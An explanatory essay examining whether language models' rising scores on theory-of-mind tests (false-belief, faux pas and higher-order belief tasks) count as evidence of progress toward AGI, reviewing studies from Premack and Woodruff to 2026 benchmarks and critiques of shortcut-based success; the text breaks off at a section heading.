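# Whether Language Models' Progress on Mental-State Tasks Is Evidence of Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence

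## What is being inferred, and from what?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to predict their behaviour from these mental states. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who sees a woman searching through her purse supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Psychologists have tested children's theory of mind since the early 1980s, usually with short stories about a character who believes something false. More recently, researchers have given the same sort of story to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Early models failed, but later ones matched or beat adults on many of the tests, and some people concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, had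 come nearer.

That conclusion runs together at least three different arguments, and an objection that sinks one of them may leave another afloat.

### A chimpanzee watching television

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called this system of inferences a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do.

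Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor failing to reach some bananas, which in one tape hung from the ceiling and in another lay outside the bars of a cage. The trainer froze the last few seconds and gave her two photographs, one showing a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. The trainer then left the room while she chose. She was right on 21 of 24 trials and made all three errors on one problem, in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before moving it.

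The meaning of Sarah's success was less clear. The experimenters had put every object into every scene, so she was not just matching objects in the photograph to objects on the screen. But she might have met similar situations in her own life and picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that she thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, though they conceded that this first experiment could not show which explanation was right. A similar dispute arose 45 years later about language models, whose basic training consists of completing sequences.

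### Two stories about false belief

Another difficulty with tests like Sarah's is that predicting what someone will do often requires no thought about their mind, a point Bloom and German (2000) credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is looking for food, one can expect them to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there. To rule this out, a false-belief task gives a character a belief that the test-taker knows to be untrue.

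Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first well-known false-belief test in 1983. In the version textbooks usually retell, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is gone. Children are asked where Maxi will look for it, and the correct answer is the cupboard. According to the paper's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reprints, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories they saw, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explained only about a fifth of the errors among the four-to-six-year-olds.

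The Sally-Anne task tests the same idea with different props. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket. A child who keeps track only of the marble says the box. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used this kind of puppet play to compare autistic children with other children, and the task has since been shorthand for the whole subject.

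In the mislabelled-container task, a child looks into a Smarties tube, finds a pencil instead of sweets, and is asked what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer studied why younger three-year-olds find this hard. They checked whether the children had forgotten the facts, did not know what such containers normally hold, or had misunderstood the question. The children still had difficulty despite all the help they were given, which suggested to the researchers that the trouble lay with the concept of a false belief.

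For a language model, the story has to be text. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses a story about a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label without opening it. The model must then complete two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, which tests whether the model correctly identifies the contents (popcorn). In the second, she phones a friend to report what she has found, and the completion should match her belief (chocolate).

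A test-taker who had only learned to make the character wrong would pass the false-belief task, so Kosinski added true-belief controls, which change the story just enough to make the character's belief correct. For instance, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label, so the word she says on the phone should now be "popcorn".

Beliefs can also be about beliefs. Suppose Sally looks back through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice. Sally now knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Anne's belief is higher-order. A belief about the marble is first-order, a belief about someone's belief about the marble is second-order, and so on. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, give the example "I think that you believe that she knows". People are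 not very good at this kind of recursion, and Premack and Woodruff estimate that they become uncomfortable with it at about four steps.

All of these are mental-state tasks, meaning test items that are supposed to be answerable only by working out what somebody believes, wants, intends or feels. The literature focuses mainly on false belief, but understanding false belief is a small part of the ability to reason about mental states. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that Western preschoolers typically understand false belief after they understand that people want different things, hold different opinions and can be ignorant of a fact, and before they understand that people can hide what they feel.

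### Language models and AGI

A language model is a large neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In the first and longest phase of training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of human writing and adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Further training makes the model answer questions and follow instructions. It takes a false-belief test as it does everything else, by continuing the text. Kosinski had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, continue the sentence about Sam's phone call a thousand times, and it produced "chocolate" every time.

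AGI is harder to define. The working sense here is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities, but published definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to such definitions, including these two, on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. On that view, "nearer to AGI" has no clear meaning, so progress on mental-state tasks cannot be evidence of progress toward it.

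### Three arguments

The most direct route from the test scores to AGI is the component argument.

1. A system that matched people across the full range of cognitive abilities would have theory of mind.
2. Mental-state tasks measure theory of mind in language models.
3. Language models have gone from failing these tasks to passing many of them.
4. So language models have gained a part of AGI, and less of the distance remains.

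Premise 1 has credible support. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* lists social cognition among the five abilities with the fewest good tests.

Premise 2 is vulnerable because a test that works on children may not work on something built differently. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal that sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead gets credit for recognising itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for animals. Hu and colleagues also distinguish two possible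 meanings of "having theory of mind": giving the answers that people give, or arriving at them by the kind of computation that people use. High scores are direct evidence only of the first. How much this weakens the component argument depends on which of the two AGI requires, which premise 1 does not specify.

The indicator argument does not need theory of mind to be a part of AGI at all.

1. In people, ability on mental-state tasks goes with general cognitive ability.
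2. The same is true of language models.
3. Language models' scores on mental-state tasks have risen a great deal.
4. So their general ability has probably risen too.

This version of the argument could hold even if the tests don't measure what they are meant to. If models solve false-belief stories by some trick, but only the generally capable ones manage it, the score is still evidence of general capability. The argument does fail if premise 2 is false, and premise 1 supports premise 2 only weakly, because correlations found in people often don't hold in machines. For example, children who are quick at arithmetic tend to be quick at other things, but a pocket calculator is quick only at arithmetic.

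Kosinski found a correlation of .98 across eleven models between scores on his two kinds of false-belief story, and suggested that a single factor explained it. The correlation bears on whether the stories measure one thing consistently, but hardly at all on whether that thing correlates with performance in mathematics or planning. Psychologists study the wider question using the general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across many different tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it somewhat surprising that debates about general intelligence in AI have mostly not used this tool.

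Lastly there is the emergence argument, which is about the training method more than about any particular model.

1. Developers trained language models to predict text, and nobody trained them to attribute mental states.
2. The models came to attribute mental states anyway.
3. A method that yields one major ability unasked is a general method, and more of it will yield the other abilities that make up AGI.
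4. So the present method leads toward AGI.

Kosinski hypothesised that theory of mind might arise as a by-product of learning to predict language, and pointed to other abilities that models had unexpectedly picked up this way, such as arithmetic and translation. This is the first half of the inference, but he did not himself draw the conclusion about AGI.

Critics disputed premise 1. In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis observed that the classic false-belief papers have more than 11,000 citations and that at least seven English Wikipedia articles discuss the experiments, so a model had probably been trained on many descriptions of them. Kosinski replied that he had written new stories, and that exposure to text about people with differing beliefs was how he expected the ability to arise. His reply is fair for a 2023 model but weaker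 for later commercial ones because, as Hu and colleagues note, developers of closed models can keep adding new test items to the training data.

Premise 3 looks even weaker, given Kosinski's own explanation that tracking beliefs helps models predict human writing, which is full of people with beliefs. If that is why the ability appeared, we have reason to expect other abilities that help as much with predicting text. But AGI also requires abilities that help little with predicting text, and the explanation gives much less reason to expect those.

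### When a score counts as evidence

All three arguments treat test scores as evidence. On the standard account, a result E supports a hypothesis H only if E is more probable when H is true than when H is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) entry calls this the weak likelihood principle. People violate it when they cite a result as support because their theory predicts it, without asking whether the rival theory predicts it too.

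The likelihood ratio turns the principle into a quantity:

likelihood ratio = (probability of E if H is true) / (probability of E if H is false)

It also fixes how far an opinion should move. Take the odds of H, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × likelihood ratio

If the result was equally probable whether or not H is true, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds of H do not change. A ratio well above one can still leave H improbable if H was improbable enough beforehand.

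Suppose that AGI does require theory of mind. Models close to AGI would then almost certainly pass a false-belief test, so a failure would be strong evidence that today's models are not close. How strongly a pass supports the claim that they are close depends almost entirely on how likely a model far from AGI would be to pass as well.

Several things raise that chance. One is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. Another is a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without using the ability being tested. A genuine theory of mind can also raise it, if a system can have one while lacking most of what else AGI requires. This last possibility gets less attention, perhaps because public debate has been about whether the ability is real.

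In the emergence argument, H is instead the hypothesis that the present training method leads to AGI, and the same score can have a different likelihood ratio for it.

### What both sides grant

Few people in this debate deny that theory of mind is relevant. In the first version of his paper, Kosinski wrote that its appearance in a language model would be a "watershed moment", partly because empathy and moral judgment depend on it. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) disputes that it had appeared, because the model failed after small changes to the stories, but still describes replicating intuitive psychology in machines as an important stepping-stone toward human-like AI. Marcus and Davis said that they would be "deeply impressed" if GPT-3 had really mastered theory of mind.

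In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described GPT-4 as an early though incomplete AGI. They based this on its handling of new problems in fields from mathematics to law, and they also credited it with a very advanced theory of mind. Marcus also made the best-known early objection to the AGI claim, calling it silly in *The Sparks of AGI?*. He wrote that the claim was so open to interpretation that one might ask whether a calculator was an early and incomplete AGI too. He also objected that GPT-4 still made things up, was unreliable, and could not plan complex tasks.

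Those complaints were about one model in the spring of 2023, and we can't assume they apply to the models of 2026. His other complaint remains more relevant. OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what GPT-4 was trained on, and Davis had told him that the company was adding users' experiments to the training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was handling new cases or had seen them before. They therefore had no way to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

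## How well do language models do on mental-state tasks?

Before 2023, language models mostly failed mental-state tasks. Kosinski cites earlier work in which RoBERTa, early versions of GPT-3 and models trained specially to answer questions all had trouble with simple ones. Scores then rose fast, though how fast depends a good deal on how one scores the models. Kosinski, for example, published two very different sets of scores for many of the same models.

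### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski used twenty stories about mislabelled containers and twenty about something that moves while the character is away. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021. According to Kosinski, the models' training data predated September 2021, so it is unlikely to include these stories.

Each story became a task with eight scenarios. One was the false-belief story itself, and three were true-belief controls. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag first, the label is correct, or a cousin phones and tells her what the bag contains. The other four scenarios repeated these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each scenario had two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model solved the task only if it got all sixteen right.

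GPT-4 solved 75% of the forty tasks. Kosinski equated this with the performance of six-year-olds, using average scores from a review of 178 studies of children. The comparison is rough, since researchers usually score children more leniently than Kosinski scored the models. GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, solved 20%, less than the average three-year-old. GPT-4 did better on tasks about containers (90%) than on tasks about moved objects (60%).

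Kosinski also fed GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time and recorded its prediction of what Sam would tell her friend. With no story, the model usually had her say she had found a bag of money. After the first sentence, which says the bag is full of popcorn, it had her say "popcorn" almost every time. When the story mentioned the false label, "chocolate" became more likely, and once the story said that Sam does not look inside, it became certain. The answer changed at about the points where a reader's would. GPT-4 was less consistent on one of the controls, in which Sam had already looked inside the bag, and still had her say "chocolate" in about 12% of a thousand completions.

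The 75% is a revised figure. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* reported higher scores in March 2023, before Kosinski rewrote some stories at the reviewers' request and added the true-belief controls.

| Model | Tasks solved, March 2023 version | Tasks solved, final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-001 (May 2020) | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
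| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95% | 75% |

Judging by the first column, the ability seems to have appeared by 2020 and been nearly complete by the end of 2022. Judging by the second, it was barely detectable until late 2022, and most of the rise came with GPT-4. A forecast based on the first column would have projected a trend that was largely due to the test's leniency.

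Rewriting the stories lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it further to 20%. The second drop suggests that the model had been answering as if the character was always wrong, which fails on the controls.

But adding the controls can lower a model's score even if they are no harder than the original stories, because the model must then get sixteen prompts right to solve a task instead of four. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of getting any prompt right and its errors are independent. If it solves 60% of the four-prompt tasks, then *p*⁴ = 0.6, and it will solve *p*¹⁶ = 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the sixteen-prompt tasks. That is a bigger fall than the one Kosinski measured. Real errors probably cluster in the harder stories, which would make this effect smaller, so the controls may well have caught some rote answering, but we can't work out how much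 from the drop alone.

The gap between the models is also smaller when measured by individual prompts. Under those assumptions, a model that solves 20% of the tasks gets about 90% of prompts right, and one that solves 75% gets about 98% right. That is a real improvement, but it looks much less like a new ability suddenly appearing.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes the correlation of .98 between scores on the two kinds of story weak support for a single factor behind both. Most of the eleven models solved no stories of either kind, while GPT-4 solved most of both. With scores this far apart, the correlation would be high almost regardless of how the few models in between performed.

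### Hints, irony and faux pas

False belief is only one thing to test. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used five tests:

- false-belief stories of the Sally-Anne type;
- hints, where the reader has to see that "It's a bit hot in here" is a request to open the window;
- irony;
- "strange stories", in which characters lie, joke or bluff and the reader has to explain why they said what they said;
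- faux pas, where somebody says something hurtful without realising it.

The researchers gave each test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, in fifteen separate chats per model. About 50 people took each test, 250 in all, and follow-up experiments brought the human total to 1,907. For the four tests that were already public, the researchers also wrote new items, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the old ones.

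The people and models that Strachan and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5, answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly. They tested GPT-3.5 in April 2023, within weeks of the version that solved only 20% of Kosinski's tasks. So that spring, someone could have reported that GPT-3.5 was as good as an adult at false-belief tasks or worse than a three-year-old, depending on the stories and the scoring rule.

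GPT-4 scored higher than people on tests of irony, hints and strange stories. It scored lower only on faux pas, with about 60% against about 90% for people, according to the figures in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026). LLaMA2, the weakest of the three models on the other tests, scored higher than people on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one run.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 could explain why Jill would be hurt, but it tended to answer that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 said that the speaker knew.

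Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might produce the right interpretation along with others but be unable to rank them. Or it might rank them correctly but decline to commit to one, which they call hyperconservatism. To decide between these explanations, they asked the model instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right.

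That result alone is not conclusive, because a model could score perfectly by always answering that the speaker didn't know. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or gave no clue, and tested both the models and 900 people. GPT-4's answers shifted with the version, as people's did, and it was unsure most often when there was no clue. LLaMA2's answers did not differ between the versions where the speaker apparently knew and those with no clue. Its perfect score on faux pas probably came from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know.

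So the model that scored lower on this test drew better inferences. Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution came from training that OpenAI had added to stop its models from making things up. If so, the low score reflected a policy about when to answer, which OpenAI could change without improving the model's understanding of people. This matters for measuring progress because a later model might gain thirty points on the faux pas test just by guessing more often.

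### Beliefs about beliefs

Street and colleagues tested how many levels of nested mental states models can track. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, on subjects such as infidelity and competition at work. Each story came with twenty true-or-false statements, ten about the characters' mental states and ten about plain facts to check comprehension.

Their numbering differs from the usual one for false beliefs because they count the test-taker's own mental state as the first order. "I think you believe" is therefore second-order, and their orders two to six correspond to one to five nested mental states among the characters.

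| Order (Street's numbering) | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Overall, GPT-4 did as well as people, and Flan-PaLM, a Google model, did slightly worse. Street and colleagues say that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test. Each order had only fourteen statements, which the researchers presented in four slightly different ways, so GPT-4's eleven-point lead at the sixth order amounts to about one and a half statements. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better.

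The 90% in the human column is probably higher than a typical adult would score alone. More than 29,000 people each judged one statement, and the researchers scored the majority's answer, so a statement that 55% of people got right counted as right. Majorities tend to do better than their members when most members are more often right than wrong. GPT-4 matched the majority's score, which is a harder standard than the paper's title suggests.

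Oddly, GPT-4 did better at the sixth order than at the fourth, and people did better at the fifth than at the fourth. Street and colleagues speculate that people switch to a different mental process at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 learned the pattern from human writing. But each order had only fourteen statements, so a few awkward ones at the fourth would produce the same dip. The researchers checked those statements and found nothing unusual, but this is still the simpler explanation.

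One comparison in the study looks relevant to the emergence argument. PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the same size and had the same initial training, but Google then trained Flan-PaLM further to follow instructions. PaLM got 59% of the mental-state statements right, where guessing would give 50%, and Flan-PaLM got 84%. On the factual statements, PaLM got only 60% right and Flan-PaLM got 94%. Because PaLM couldn't reliably say whether a plain fact was in the story, it was failing at the question format, and its mental-state score is little evidence of whether it can represent minds. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the ability came from the later training rather than from predicting text.

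In their 2024 preprint, Street and colleagues wrote that the best models had "developed a generalised capacity for ToM". They removed this claim from the abstract of the journal version, published in January 2026, and in the discussion they describe the results as preliminary evidence from true-or-false choices in a controlled setting. A test of 140 statements can't support a much stronger conclusion.

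### Scores in 2026

GPT-4 is now an old model, and many of the tests it took no longer distinguish good models from one another. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 types, most of them adapted from tests that psychologists use. The models were released between July 2023 and late 2025, with GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max among the newest. The early models in the Llama 2 family answered roughly half the questions correctly, while the best of the late-2025 models answered more than 80% correctly. For most items of the types that earlier benchmarks already covered, even the average score across all 22 models was between 90% and 100%.

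The models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language such as lies, jokes and sarcasm, with most scores between 80% and 95%. Tong and colleagues count faux pas as non-literal language. Multiple-choice questions make it harder for a model to answer that the story doesn't give enough information, so they may remove the problem GPT-4 had with Jill's curtains.

The models did worst on perception, which here means working out what a scene looks like from where someone else is standing. Their median score was about 20%, while guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Scores below chance suggest that something in the questions drew the models to a particular wrong answer, as would happen if they described the scene from the wrong point of view. In the perception task for which Tong and colleagues list a figure for human agreement, two annotators working separately gave the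 same answer more than 90% of the time.

A gap also appeared on some very simple questions about knowledge. The See-Know task requires recognising that someone who has looked at a thing knows about it, while someone who hasn't may not. Children master this early, but GPT-5.1 scored 62%, compared with 96% on questions about people who hide their feelings, which children master later.

These numbers have three weaknesses. First, Tong and colleagues' human baseline is how often two annotators agreed, which shows that a question is clear but not how an untrained adult would do. Second, GPT-5.1 drafted most of the questions, along with proposed answers that people then checked, so its own scores may be inflated. Third, the models were instructed to answer without giving any explanation or reasoning. A person who had to say immediately how a room looks from the far corner might also do poorly.

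That last weakness matters less if working through the problem wouldn't have raised the scores on perception, and the evidence on this is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental-state task. But the ordinary models did better in every pairing on another benchmark, ToMATO, and in most pairings on HiToM, a test of higher-order belief.

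*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that gives the right answer also gets the rest of the story right. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but still get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. The researchers asked models to list the facts of each of 895 stories from ToMBench, and then what every character believes, including beliefs about one another.

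Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It answered 81% of the ordinary questions about the stories correctly, but scored only 62 out of 100 for its lists of facts and beliefs. The list score, called F1, combines the share of the model's list that was in the reference list with the share of the reference list that the model found. Models recovered the facts of a story more reliably than what each character believed about them. Some answered every question about a story correctly and still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was away.

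The score of 62 does not mean that the model has 62% of a person's understanding, because the reference lists were written by another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers compared Claude's lists with ones that people had drawn up for 21 other stories, Claude scored only 73. The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5 judged whether two beliefs matched, and when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced it with Llama 3.3, every model in the comparison gained between 14 and 19 points. The ranking of the models changed little, so the study is better evidence about what is relatively hard for models than about how good they are.

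In a second part, the researchers gave the models the beliefs to classify. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time about how deeply a belief was nested, but only 67% of the time about whether a piece of information was private to one character, shared by some or known to all. The other models also did comparatively badly on the latter task, scoring between 56% and 75%. This result and the See-Know result come from tests with little in common in their design, and both suggest that the 2025 models were weak at tracking who had access to what information.

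Models may show the same weakness with conversations. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran part of a benchmark in which a model reads a conversation and then answers questions about it, including who has access to a given piece of information. The post concludes that newer models still lag behind the human baseline, which the benchmark's creators had set with graduate students.

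Language models have little room left to improve on the older tests. The evidence suggests that they have reached the level of adults on short written stories about a single false belief, and on hints, irony and lies. GPT-4 was already at or near that level in 2023. Models are also strong on common emotions and desires, although the comparison with people is less exact. The evidence does not support the claim that they match adults at seeing a scene from someone else's position or working out who knows what.

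Nearly all of the low scores are from models released in 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since. The best score on a broad test rose from about 50% to more than 80% in under two and a half years, so some of these gaps may already have closed.

The pattern of the gaps is still strange. To pass the Sally-Anne task, a test-taker has to grasp that Sally doesn't know about the move because she didn't see it. The See-Know task tests little beyond that step, yet GPT-5.1 missed more than a third of the questions. A person who understood the Sally-Anne task would find the See-Know task trivial. Either the See-Know questions have a flaw that causes models to fail, or models pass the Sally-Anne task partly because its form is familiar.

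## Do the scores reflect belief tracking or shortcuts?

GPT-5.1's trouble with the See-Know task is puzzling only if models pass the Sally-Anne task by working out what Sally believes. Models could reach the answer "the basket" in other ways, each of which would lead to different mistakes.

### Ways to reach the right answer

One possible shortcut is recall, where the model's training data included the story, or a close copy, and the model completes it the same way again. If recall explained the scores, they would collapse on newly written stories, but they mostly haven't. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the objection that Strachan and colleagues overestimated GPT-4 because its training data probably included the published tests. But GPT-4 scored similarly on Strachan and colleagues' new items, which suggests that little of its score came from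 remembering exact wordings.

A model could also respond to a surface cue, a feature of the story that usually goes with the right answer. In the popcorn story, the rule "repeat the word on the label" gives the right answer about Sam's belief. The rule also works when popcorn and chocolate are swapped, without any reference to Sam. Kosinski argues that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorised solution to the swapped versions and to his controls, but the label rule shows that this isn't so for the swapped versions. The rule fails only when Sam has another way of knowing what is in the bag. A model that follows the label is then almost always wrong, which distinguishes it from a model that guesses between the two snacks and is right half the time.

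Hu and colleagues distinguish such quirks of the test items from patterns that a model learns from text in general. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. If such patterns explain the scores, a model's answers should change with the wording and plausibility of the scenario, even when the character's information stays the same.

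The remaining possibility is that the model tracks beliefs, meaning that it keeps some record of what each character has seen or heard and answers from that. If so, its answers should change when a character's information changes, but not when only the wording does. It could still make mistakes, as people do even though they track beliefs.

All of these could be true of one model. Kosinski accepts that recall and language patterns probably account for some of the right answers he recorded, so the dispute is about the rest, and partly about who has the burden of proof. Ullman recommends starting from a strong presumption that a model does not have theory of mind. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose the milder approach of ruling out alternatives such as associative learning, as researchers do with animals. Morgan's Canon, a traditional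 rule in animal research, favours explaining behaviour by "lower" mental faculties where possible. It is hard to apply to language models because a network with billions of adjustable numbers can store a great many separate cues, and it isn't obvious that storing thousands of cues is simpler than keeping track of who saw what.

### A transparent bag

In early 2023, Ullman altered two of Kosinski's stories so that the character should no longer have a false belief. He gave them to davinci-003, the best-performing model in the preprint Kosinski had just released.

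In the best-known alteration, the bag of popcorn is made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside", and the label still reads "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label. Most readers would expect her to notice the popcorn, but the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

Ullman tried two prompts with each altered story. One used the verb "believes" or "thinks". The other had the model complete a sentence about what Sam, who is delighted with her find, loves eating, or about where a character will look for a cat that someone has moved. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer.

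| Change to the story | After "believes" or "thinks" | After the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes him or her | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
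| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The question about Mark is probably the strongest evidence against belief tracking. He moved the cat himself, so predicting where he thinks it is requires no knowledge of plastic or eyesight. The model still predicted with near certainty that he would think it was in the basket where John had left it. However, the story includes the rather misleading statement that John and Mark don't know what happened while they were away, which might briefly confuse a human reader too.

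The wording of the prompt also mattered. In all eight cases the wrong answer was more probable after "believes" or "thinks". With the transparent bag, the model gave the right answer to the other prompt, "popcorn", a probability of 58%. Ullman had first reported a wrong answer there as well, but later traced it to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag", which made "chocolate" the more likely completion. The model was therefore not relying only on what Sam could see.

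Ullman argues that failures like these eight should outweigh a high average, even one built on dozens of successes. He gives the analogy of a machine that answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to call this machine more than 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy products and never learned a general method, which would carry over to larger numbers.

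The argument is sound as long as the altered item requires only the ability being tested. Even the multiplication example doesn't fully meet this condition, since many people who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

### Does the model know what "transparent" means?

Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks, and that a few failures do not prove that a model never succeeds or show how often it does. He added that a failure can have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested. Underprivileged children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was. Similarly, davinci-003 may have failed the stories about transparent containers because it did not understand transparency.

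The complaint about sampling is fair. Ullman mentions trying cases that he doesn't describe in full, so we don't know how often the model succeeded. But he wanted to know how the model succeeded rather than how often, and a few well-chosen failures can be informative about that. The defence about transparency also doesn't explain the failures in the stories about the trusted friend, Sam's own label or Mark, because nothing in those stories is transparent.

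Natalie Shapira and colleagues addressed the sampling problem by applying Ullman's alterations systematically to Kosinski's stories. Their paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that Shapira's team found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time when the mislabelled container was transparent. That result concerns models from 2023, but it showed that Ullman's findings were not just due to his choice of examples.

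Pi and colleagues then tested Kosinski's explanation. In one of their fourteen stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers spelled out one missing step at a time and ran each story twenty times per model.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
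| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

On the basic version, both models scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, as the label rule predicts. Explaining transparency in plainer words made no difference. Pi and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the models understood the word, but it gives Kosinski's explanation no support. Adding that Anna recognized the contents helped GPT-4 most.

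The phrase "what is inside" may explain part of the gain by drawing GPT-4's answer away from the label. The verb seems to account for the other 34 points, because GPT-4 reached only 56% on the version in which Anna visualizes the contents, which has the same phrase. A model that followed only the label would have kept answering "jam", so by 2023 GPT-4 was doing more than that. Pi and colleagues add that their rewordings are no closer to Kosinski's originals than Shapira's were, so the gain is unlikely to have come from resemblance to familiar examples.

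Keller and Eisenmann read this experiment as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited model of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. That seems too generous. Telling GPT-4 that Anna recognizes the ice cream very nearly tells it that she knows it is ice cream, so the sentence that rescued its performance also gave it much of the mental-state inference it was supposed to make. Pi and colleagues themselves describe the inference from looking to recognizing as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. The See-Know task tests a similar inference, and GPT-5.1 still had difficulty with that task more than two years later.

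### People find the altered stories harder too

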